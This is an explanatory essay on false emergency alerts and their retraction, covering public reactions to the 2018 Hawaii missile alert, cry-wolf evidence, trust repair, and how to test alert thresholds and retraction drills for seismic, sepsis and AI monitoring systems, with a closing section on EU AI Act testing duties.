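Officials took 38 minutes to correct the Hawaii missile alert of 2018, and tweets show what people thought afterward. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compared tweets from those 38 minutes with tweets from the next 38. After removing reposts, the researchers read 5,880 tweets from before the correction and 8,650 from after it, and grouped them by theme.

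Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they still shared information and expressed emotion, but they also began to blame the agency, often for taking so long, and to complain that they hadn't known how to shelter from a missile. Some also began to ask how they could trust the next alert.

After the correction, attempts to check whether the alert was real no longer appeared as a theme, which suggests that most people believed the correction. But the study doesn't give the number of tweets in each theme, so the mistrust could have come from many people or a few. The search also covered anyone who tweeted about the alert, so it may have included people who didn't receive it. One tweet, for example, invites readers to imagine waking up to such a message.

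Two psychologists, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, collected 1.2 million tweets from six weeks before Hawaii's false missile alert to 18 days after it. The tweets came from 14,830 users who followed local governments and radio stations, and so were more likely to live in Hawaii. Warren (2019) reported in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* that the share of tweets with words such as "afraid" or "worried" rose from about 3% on a normal day to about 8% on the day of the alert, and took two days to settle.

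Anxiety kept rising until the correction reached phones, although the agency had already posted on Twitter that the alert was false. According to UC Irvine (2019), some people didn't know whether to believe the corrective tweets, even though 35,000 users had reposted them. A tweet looks less official than the phone alert it contradicts, which is another reason to send a retraction over the channel that carried the alert.

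Users who had written no anxious words before the alert took 41 hours to settle, while those with a moderate level of earlier anxiety took 23. A small group with the highest earlier anxiety used fewer anxious words afterwards. Jones and Silver suggest that the scare may have given these users a new perspective. Part of this drop may be statistical, because people chosen for an unusually anxious few weeks tend to look calmer later, whatever happens. Counting words is also a crude measure of feelings.

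University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey which found that island residents looked for information that could confirm the threat and help them decide what to do. McGinnis, by contrast, described widespread panic. Many people were probably terrified but still acted fairly sensibly.

The scare may have led some people to prepare. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 209 adults on Oahu in the weeks after the alert. Those who had felt more anxious were more likely to make and practice an emergency plan afterwards. The sample was not random, and people who worry about emergencies may be more likely both to feel anxious and to make plans.

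### Whether false alerts make people ignore later ones

The best-known fear about false alerts is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alerts because earlier ones were false. Tornado warnings provide the most evidence, because the United States issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms. Researchers usually measure this with the false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado ÷ all warnings

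The strongest evidence for the effect comes from deaths and injuries. A regression analysis of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 compared areas with different false alarm ratios while holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The result held under several definitions of the area and period.

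Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

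Another survey analysis found that the county's actual ratio predicted how people responded, but not what they believed the ratio to be. People may react to their own experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering.

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Death counts are objective, but deaths depend on housing, the time of day and the strength of the storm as well as on how people respond, and a regression can only adjust for factors in its data. In a survey, researchers can ask people directly how they would respond, but people may overstate how quickly they would shelter. A survey of one region may also cover too narrow a range of ratios to reveal an effect.

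People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado misses a town by five miles, one resident may call the warning false and another may call it a near miss. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) compares warnings to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison suits a warning about a storm that could have produced a tornado, but it hardly suits an alert from an AI monitor that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, because there was never any danger.

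On balance, frequent false alarms seem likely to cause a modest cry-wolf effect, and the casualty figures are too serious to dismiss. Even a modest effect matters when an operator sets a threshold. In the rare-disaster example, the lower threshold caught 99 of 100 disasters with 10,000 false alerts, and the higher one caught 90 with only 100. If 80% of people act on an alert when false ones are rare, then with the higher threshold 72% of the people in danger would get an alert and act on it (0.90 × 0.80). The lower threshold would protect more people only if at least 73% of them still responded (0.72 ÷ 0.99), so a drop from 80% to 72% would cancel the benefit of catching nine more disasters.

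After a single false alert, people will usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false one happened, according to Mackie's guidance. Repeated false alerts are more dangerous. In Carnation, Washington, a town below the Tolt Dam, sirens have wrongly announced more than once that the dam had failed. One resident who had rushed to evacuate told the magazine Nautilus that next time she would wait and check. If the dam really failed, checking could use up the time she needed to get away.

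Operators can also change what an alert claims. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) argues that people lose confidence fastest when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. This works for a volcano that may erupt within weeks, but it is less useful for an earthquake alert, which has to make people take cover within seconds.

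### Surveys after recent false alerts

No one seems to have published a survey yet of people who received the false earthquake alerts in Nevada in 2025 or Japan in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Israel, where on 26 October 2024 the earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake. The system sent the country's first public earthquake alert to more than a million people.

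Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly after the alert. Only some areas had received it, so the researchers could compare people who got it with people who didn't. Most respondents still intended to follow earthquake alerts and were fairly tolerant of false ones, though less so than of false missile alerts.

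The country was at war and people had received missile alerts almost daily for a year, so they may have found some false alerts acceptable. The same difference may not appear in other countries. The survey also measured what people intended to do in the next earthquake, so how they will actually behave is still unknown.

*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a questionnaire, that the evacuation warning mistakenly sent to all of Los Angeles County in January 2025 had little effect on trust in phone alerts. The unhappiest people were those who had to evacuate but got their alert late or not at all. People who had received more alerts trusted them more, but this doesn't show that sending more alerts builds trust, because people near the fires got the most alerts and had the most use for them.

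These results fit an earlier survey, *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast* (Bostrom, McBride and colleagues, 2022). Most people tolerated errors, and some wanted alerts for weaker earthquakes than officials had proposed, but they expected a quick explanation. At Ridgecrest, though, a line about an investigation only confused people. A sender can avoid this by putting the safety information first and adding the cause only when the cause can be stated in a few plain words.

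### Why a withdrawn claim can still influence people

People can understand and remember a retraction but still rely on the claim it withdrew. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In one experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet was empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when researchers asked questions such as why there was so much smoke.

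The usual explanation is that people keep relying on the withdrawn cause because the correction doesn't give them another. Once participants learned that the closet was empty, they had nothing to explain the fire. Those who were also told of another cause, such as arson, relied much less on the paint and gas. Warning people about the effect in advance also helps, but neither measure reliably eliminates it.

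These experiments used written stories, so applying their results to live alerts is an inference. Explaining what caused a false alert probably matters most when the alert accuses someone. If a police officer hears only that a gun alert is canceled, they may still wonder why the software flagged that student. Adding that the object was a bag of chips gives the officer a different explanation for the image. A school that withdraws an alert about a violent essay should record that a teacher had assigned the topic, so that the next counselor to open the file sees the reason for the essay as well as the flag and the cancellation.

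The replacement explanation has to be true. Los Angeles County blamed damaged cell towers for its repeated alerts, and a congressional inquiry later rejected that account. If the cause is unknown, the sender can still give people an established fact, such as that no other instrument in the area recorded any shaking. A guess may have to be corrected too, and people may continue to believe it after the correction.

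A retraction should repeat the false claim, because people might not otherwise know which alert the sender means. Repeating the claim could make it more familiar, but experiments have mostly found this risk to be small when the correction is clear.

### Repairing trust in an automated system

After the false evacuation alerts in Los Angeles, the county's emergency director, Kevin McGowan, apologized at a press conference and told reporters, "This is not human-driven," according to L.A. Taco (2025). This was useful because residents now knew that nobody was deliberately sending the alerts. But it may also have worried them, since it meant that nobody was in control of the alerts.

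Researchers have tested apologies, explanations and promises mainly with robots. In one experiment, 319 participants went through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. The robot regained some trust if it apologized or promised to do better when participants next had to decide whether to follow it, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake.

In another experiment, people worked alongside a robot that made several mistakes and responded to each with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well. After repeated mistakes, none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

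If the results carry over to alerts, an operator shouldn't expect much from an apology in the retraction itself, and can leave it out to save space for the safety statement. Shortly before the next test or fire season, the operator could instead remind people what it has fixed. This shouldn't wait until the next real alert, when people who need to flee have no time to read about a software repair. Any promise to improve should also be specific enough for outsiders to check, like Genasys's new warning to staff when an alert has no target area, rather than a general promise to take mistakes seriously.

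Personal contact may help where alerts concern individuals. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports interviews about software that would predict a relapse from phone data. Participants who expected a person to supervise the alerts tended not to mind false ones, because they could tell the nurse who called that they were fine. But the system was only a proposal, and they might have answered differently about an alert that brought the police instead of a call from a nurse.

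False alerts and missed events damage trust differently. False alerts mainly reduce compliance, people's willingness to act when an alert comes. Misses mainly reduce reliance, their willingness to relax when there is no alert. A driver who has had many false collision warnings may brake late at the next one, while a driver whose system has missed a hazard may watch the road more closely.

The size of these effects varies across experiments with drivers. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) tested warning sounds with misses in one experiment and with both misses and false alarms in another. In the second, participants ignored the sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper also reviews earlier simulator studies. Some found that false alarms made drivers comply less, and others found no difference. In one of these studies, false alarms helped, because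 drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a real hazard.

An operator under pressure after a false alert will be tempted to promise fewer of them. The simplest way to keep that promise is to raise the threshold for sending alerts, but people in Los Angeles who had to flee without a timely alert were angrier than those who got one by mistake. The operator should therefore publish how many false alerts the change will prevent and how many more real events the system will probably miss.

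## Testing alert thresholds and retractions before deployment

An operator can estimate both numbers before a new threshold takes effect by replaying recordings of past events, simulating events nobody has recorded, running the system on live data without sending its alerts, and then releasing it to a few users. Recordings and simulations can include hundreds of dangerous events but leave out much of the real system, while live tests include nearly all of it but may run for years without a real danger.

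### Replaying recorded events

Since 2016, ShakeAlert's developers have had a platform for testing code changes before they go live. According to *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*, by Cochran, Kohler and colleagues, the platform replays more than 120 recorded events, feeding the software one second of data at a time to simulate a live feed. The testing is independent of code development, so the people who wrote a change don't decide whether it passed.

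The recordings include significant West Coast earthquakes since 1999. They also include signals that could trigger false alerts, such as instrument calibrations, dead channels, leap-second corrections and distant earthquakes, some of which already had. A test collection needs both kinds, because a detector that never issued an alert would pass a test of only false triggers. The operator of an AI monitor could build a similar collection from the monitor's mistakes, such as an essay wrongly flagged as a threat.

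The platform compares the first alert for each earthquake with the official catalog. The score for magnitude is:

score = 100% × (2 − error in magnitude) ÷ 2

An estimate that is off by 0.5 scores 75%, and one off by 2 or more scores zero. The location score falls to zero at an error of 100 km. Because these scores use only the first alert, software that quickly corrected its mistakes would score no better than software that never did. A separate assessment of the predicted shaking includes later updates.

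Each recording of a local earthquake ends five minutes after the earthquake began. Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning stood for about eight minutes, so testing a retraction that slow would require longer recordings.

Replaying the same recording doesn't always give the same result. ShakeAlert's software processes data from many stations in parallel, in an order that varies slightly from run to run. The estimates usually vary by less than 5%, but the number of alerts sometimes changes too. The testers therefore run four to eight copies of the system and average the results. Averaging works well for magnitude, but it could hide a false alert that occurred in only one of eight runs, so the testers should count every run that produced a false alert.

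### Testing whether a model is consistent

Repeated testing matters even more for language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

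Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This is a bad sign for monitors that watch camera feeds. But the researchers built the test from tasks that at least one of five models had failed, so these rates don't predict how often a monitor would be wrong about ordinary footage.

Suppose a monitor correctly classifies a harmless object 97% of the time, and a camera films that object once every school day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in 20 school days is 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). A single test would have a 97% chance of missing the problem. An operator should therefore replay each recording many times, with small changes to the lighting or wording, and pass the monitor on that recording only if every run is correct.

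### What recordings leave out

ShakeAlert's replays leave out the one to three seconds that data usually take to arrive and the time needed to deliver an alert, so warnings come earlier in the test than they would in real use. The test platform also couldn't yet simulate late data or a network outage when Cochran and colleagues described it in 2018.

A communications fault later helped cause the false Nevada alert of December 2025. USGS can add the five false readings from that morning to the collection, but replaying them would test only that combination of faults, and a different line could fail next time.

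*Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers* points out that the historical records are mostly of older earthquakes, or of earthquakes outside ShakeAlert's network or abroad. ShakeAlert's stations have changed since the older earthquakes, so replaying the records also means partly testing the software on an outdated network.

### Simulated events

Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Testers could replay the Nevada recording a thousand times, corrupting the data from a different group of stations each time. They could also simulate earthquakes that no instrument has recorded.

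*Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* describes a test of this second kind. The system had trouble distinguishing earthquakes that struck close together in time and space, and a foreshock could make it miss the large earthquake that followed. Even then, its algorithms often estimated the shaking more accurately than the location and magnitude. In Japan, similar confusion between earthquakes has led to false warnings, so tests with simulated sequences should count both missed and false warnings.

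For an AI monitor, a simulation might use actors carrying props or an invented log of an intrusion. But designers can simulate only what they think of, as the designers of ACAS X found with parallel runways. A learned model may also respond to a quirk of the invented data, such as the neatness of a fake log written by an engineer, and then fail on real data.

### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial runs the system on live data and records its alerts without sending them. ShakeAlert's testers run new code this way for at least two weeks, on servers that receive the same data as the public system. Hospitals may have the longest record of silent trials on learned models, which they use to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

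Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations, including one that Wong, Otles and other researchers published in 2021, found that the model ranked patients poorly and gave badly calibrated scores, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic released a second version in 2022, which scores each patient every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

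*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran silently. The data cover 11 weeks in 2024 and 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The table gives the results at the alert threshold that Epic recommended for a first evaluation. The number of alerts per day is calculated from the paper's figures.

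| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that the system catches | 62% |
| Share of alerts that are true | Real events among everything the system flags | 14.5% |
| Alerts per day | How much work the system gives its recipients | About 58 flagged hospitalizations |
| Warning time | Time from the alert to the event | Median of 2 hours |

A silent trial measures accuracy more cleanly than a live one because nobody reacts to the alerts. Wong and colleagues studied the sepsis model while staff could see its alerts. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the usual definition of sepsis in hospital records. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after hospitals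 introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small.

A silent trial can't show whether staff would notice an alert, believe it or see its retraction. It also raises an ethical problem, since the monitor may detect a real danger and send no warning. Before the trial starts, the operator should decide who will look at the recorded alerts, how soon, and when that person must act on one.

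Testers also need to check which cases a trial leaves out. Epic's second version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

### How a good AUC can hide too many alerts

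Developers often summarize a detector's performance with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alert rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so an operator can't use it alone to predict what share of alerts will be true. The rare-disaster detector has an AUC of about 0.99999 if its scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, but only about 1 in 100 of its alerts is true.

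In a study of 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, Wong and colleagues set each alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
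| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis than of Oregon's, where sepsis was more than three times as common. In the last column, every score above the threshold counts as an alert. Even at the best site, staff would have to deal with or silence about 21 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours.

The AUC also depends on what the evaluator counts. In Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 evaluation in an emergency department, the second version had an AUC of 0.90. At the Boston hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis within eight hours. With the hourly checks, the share of alerts that were true fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

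The first method makes the model look better than it is because it uses information that staff don't have when an alert arrives. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alert earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alert. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a nurse has to decide about each alert when it arrives.

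The hourly figure of 0.62 may be too low for other hospitals. The Boston hospitals used Epic's general version, while Wong and colleagues' sites had tuned the model to their own patients and got 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each score over a 12-hour period. The two teams also defined sepsis and combined their results differently. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own patients to learn which figure is closer.

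Many hospitals limit alerts by muting further ones about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that most of the remaining ones would still be false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Similarly, if a monitor retracts an alert about a student and then mutes alerts about that student for the rest of the day, it could miss a real threat that afternoon.

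### Checking the stated probabilities

A system that alerts and retracts at set probabilities also needs a calibration curve. The operator groups past cases by the probability the system gave them, then plots the share of each group that turned out to be real against that probability. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. If 400 cases had an average stated probability of 25% but only 40 were real, their point would lie at 10%, far below the line, which would show that the system overstates the danger in such cases.

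Retractions depend on the lowest part of the curve, which is the hardest to measure. In the evacuation example, the system alerts at 2% and retracts at 1%. If it gave 1,000 cases a probability of 1% and 10 were real, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 cases and 1 real event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%, which would make retraction a serious mistake.

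Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it isn't an absolute probability. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. Operators have to convert such a score into a probability using local data before applying the cost rule.

### Staged release

After a silent trial, an operator can send real alerts to a small group. Before ShakeAlert alerted the public, it sent alerts only to selected users, some of whom tried out automatic responses. Its prototype covered California in 2016 and the whole West Coast in 2017.

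Unlike a silent trial, a staged release shows whether people understand the message and whether machines respond as planned. Early users may be unusually patient, though, because they volunteered and know the system is new. Few of them are likely to experience a real emergency during the staged release.

An operator can also introduce the escalation steps in stages. A school monitor might send alerts only to reviewers for the first few months, then to principals, and to the police only after its retractions have reliably reached everyone who received the alerts. The operator should write down in advance what would stop the rollout, such as one person acting on an alert after it was withdrawn, because otherwise the operator will be tempted to explain away each failure.

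### How much testing is enough

A short test without a false alert proves very little. If a system sends an average of r false alerts a year, the chance that it sends none in N years is e^(−rN), assuming that false alerts occur independently and at a steady rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

upper bound = 3 ÷ N false alerts a year

To show with 95% confidence that a system sends fewer than one false alert a year, an operator needs three years without one. Similarly, if a system catches 20 out of 20 real events, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is above about 86%, because a system that catches 86% of real events has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

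| Test result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No false alert in two weeks | Fewer than 78 false alerts a year |
| No false alert in one year | Fewer than 3 a year |
| No false alert in three years | Fewer than 1 a year |
| One false alert in three years | Fewer than 1.6 a year |
| 20 of 20 real events caught | Sensitivity above 86% |
| 19 of 20 real events caught | Sensitivity above 78% |
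| 299 of 299 real events caught | Sensitivity above 99% |

ShakeAlert's two-week minimum is thus long enough to catch crashes and overloaded servers, but far too short to measure rare false alerts. Those have to be measured mostly with the replays.

A good system can fail a strict test. If it averages one false alert every three years, it has only a 37% chance of sending none in a three-year test, so an operator who treated any false alert as a failure would usually reject it.

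Testing at many sites saves time, because 36 similar schools provide as much data in a month as one school does in three years. But data from June alone doesn't cover December fog or the football season. The upper bound on the false alert rate also applies to each school, not to the whole system. If 10 schools go a year without a false alert, the rate could still be 0.3 false alerts a year per school, and an operator who then expanded to 1,000 schools could face 300 a year.

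Real events are harder to collect. The disaster in the earlier example occurs about once every two years, so observing 20 would take about 40 years. Developers therefore have to estimate sensitivity to such dangers from recordings and simulations, and the 86% figure holds only if future events resemble the ones in the test.

If an operator tries 50 alert thresholds on the same recordings and reports the results for the best one, some of that threshold's success will be luck, even in a large test. The operator should choose the threshold on one set of recordings and measure its performance on another.

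### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold that limits one kind of error, whatever model produced the scores. To limit false alerts, an operator collects the scores from n harmless periods that the model did not train on, and sets the threshold at the highest of them. If the next harmless period is like the others, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore limited:

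chance of a false alert in a harmless period ≤ 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 9,999 one-minute periods, or about a week of data, the lowest false-alert rate that conformal methods can guarantee is 1 in 10,000 periods. Limiting false alerts to about one a year would take at least a year of harmless data, so these methods don't avoid the sample-size problem.

The same reasoning can limit missed events. If an operator has the scores from 19 real events and alerts whenever a new score is at least as high as the lowest of them, the chance of missing the next event is at most 1 in 20. This rule may produce a great many false alerts, because one weak event among the 19 could lower the threshold.

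The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Alert data often break this assumption. Stormy minutes tend to cluster, updates change the scores, and attackers deliberately change their behavior. Some versions adjust the threshold after each error to keep the long-run error rate near its target, but they work only if the operator learns fairly soon whether each alert was right.

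The guarantee also holds only on average. An unusually calm week of data can produce a threshold that is too low, and a limit that holds overall may fail for some groups. At the Boston hospitals, the sepsis model caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in patients under 34. An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but the younger group had only 54 cases on which to base one.

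A limit on the false alert rate also doesn't determine what share of alerts will be true, because that share varies with the base rate. A conformal threshold is a sensible starting point for a silent trial, but it can't replace the trial.

### Drills for retractions

An operator also has to test what happens after a false alert. The hospital evaluations did not cover this, so the drills below are inferred from earlier failures. In each drill, testers put an alert into a closed copy of the system, and the staff on duty handle it.

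| Drill | What it tests | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert arrives at night, when no manager answers the phone | Whether duty staff can retract it themselves | Ontario |
| An alert goes to a much larger area than staff selected | Whether the correction reaches everyone who got the alert | Los Angeles |
| Reviewers cancel an alert after someone has forwarded a screenshot | Whether anyone checks the alert's status before acting | Kenwood |
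| A true alert goes out, then the nearest sensor fails | Whether staff take missing data as a sign of safety | Chile and Palu |

Testers should time each correction and record how long staff took to notice the error, decide to correct it and send the correction. They should report the slowest drill as well as the median. If nine drills take 4 minutes and one at 3 a.m. takes 50, the median is still 4 minutes, even though the night shift may have a problem.

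Testers also need to know what share of the people who got the alert saw the correction. If 15 people take part in each of 20 drills and all of them see every correction, the formula for sensitivity gives a true share above 99%. That figure is too high if one broken phone route could cut off all 15 people at once, so testers should switch off a route in some drills to check whether the backup works.

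Drills must include some true alerts. If every alert is false, staff will learn to retract everything and will still score well. Mixing in recordings of real events lets testers count wrong retractions, the most dangerous error. A team that wrongly retracts none of 20 true alerts could still retract up to 14% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence. Testing 300 recordings without a wrong retraction would lower that limit to 1%. Software can get through that many, but a team of people hardly can.

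Drills can cause false alerts, as they did in Hawaii and Ontario. The practice system should be completely separate from the public one, and a supervisor should know about the drill even if the staff don't. To test delivery to real phones, the operator can send volunteers a message clearly labeled as a test.

An operator should repeat the replays and at least one drill after every update, because a faulty update contributed to Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning. Full tests have to be quick, or people under pressure will skip them. Smith, McGuire and Bunn (2023) report in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Testing Platform* that ShakeAlert's team was moving its replays to the cloud to make them much faster.

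An AI monitor may change without any action by its operator if the company that supplies the model replaces it. The operator should use a fixed version and switch only after testing the new one. After switching, it can keep the old version running silently for a while, as Wong and colleagues' hospitals did with Epic's first model, and look closely at any case where the two disagree.

### What the law requires

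*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test "high-risk" AI systems before anyone sells or uses them. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the article doesn't specify any numbers. A developer could comply by setting a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of alerts per day before seeing the results, which would also prevent it from changing those limits to fit the results.

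Article 9 requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them throughout the system's life. It doesn't mention retractions, but there is a good argument that developers must plan for withdrawing a false alert that sends armed police to a school, because such an alert is foreseeable after Kenwood.

The Act's high-risk category includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities for them (European Union (2024)). The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples. A system that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency is also high-risk. A wildfire system is high-risk if it triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to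 send them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* leaves out systems that only look for signs of a disaster, such as those that monitor seismic activity, because they don't decide where to send emergency services. This is a strange place to draw the line for false alerts, since a monitor that wrongly tells a million people to flee could do far more harm than a dispatch system that wrongly sends out a fire engine. Such a monitor might still be high-risk under another part of the Act. The examples also come from a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026.

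School gun detectors are harder to classify. One that called the police by itself would probably count as dispatching them. The classification is less clear for a detector that alerts school staff, as Omnilert's does, because people decide whether to call.

None of these testing duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A sepsis model could fall into the second group.

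Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A private operator could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old monitor's design unchanged, which might discourage it from fixing the causes of false alerts. A public emergency call center that starts using a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the testing rules apply.
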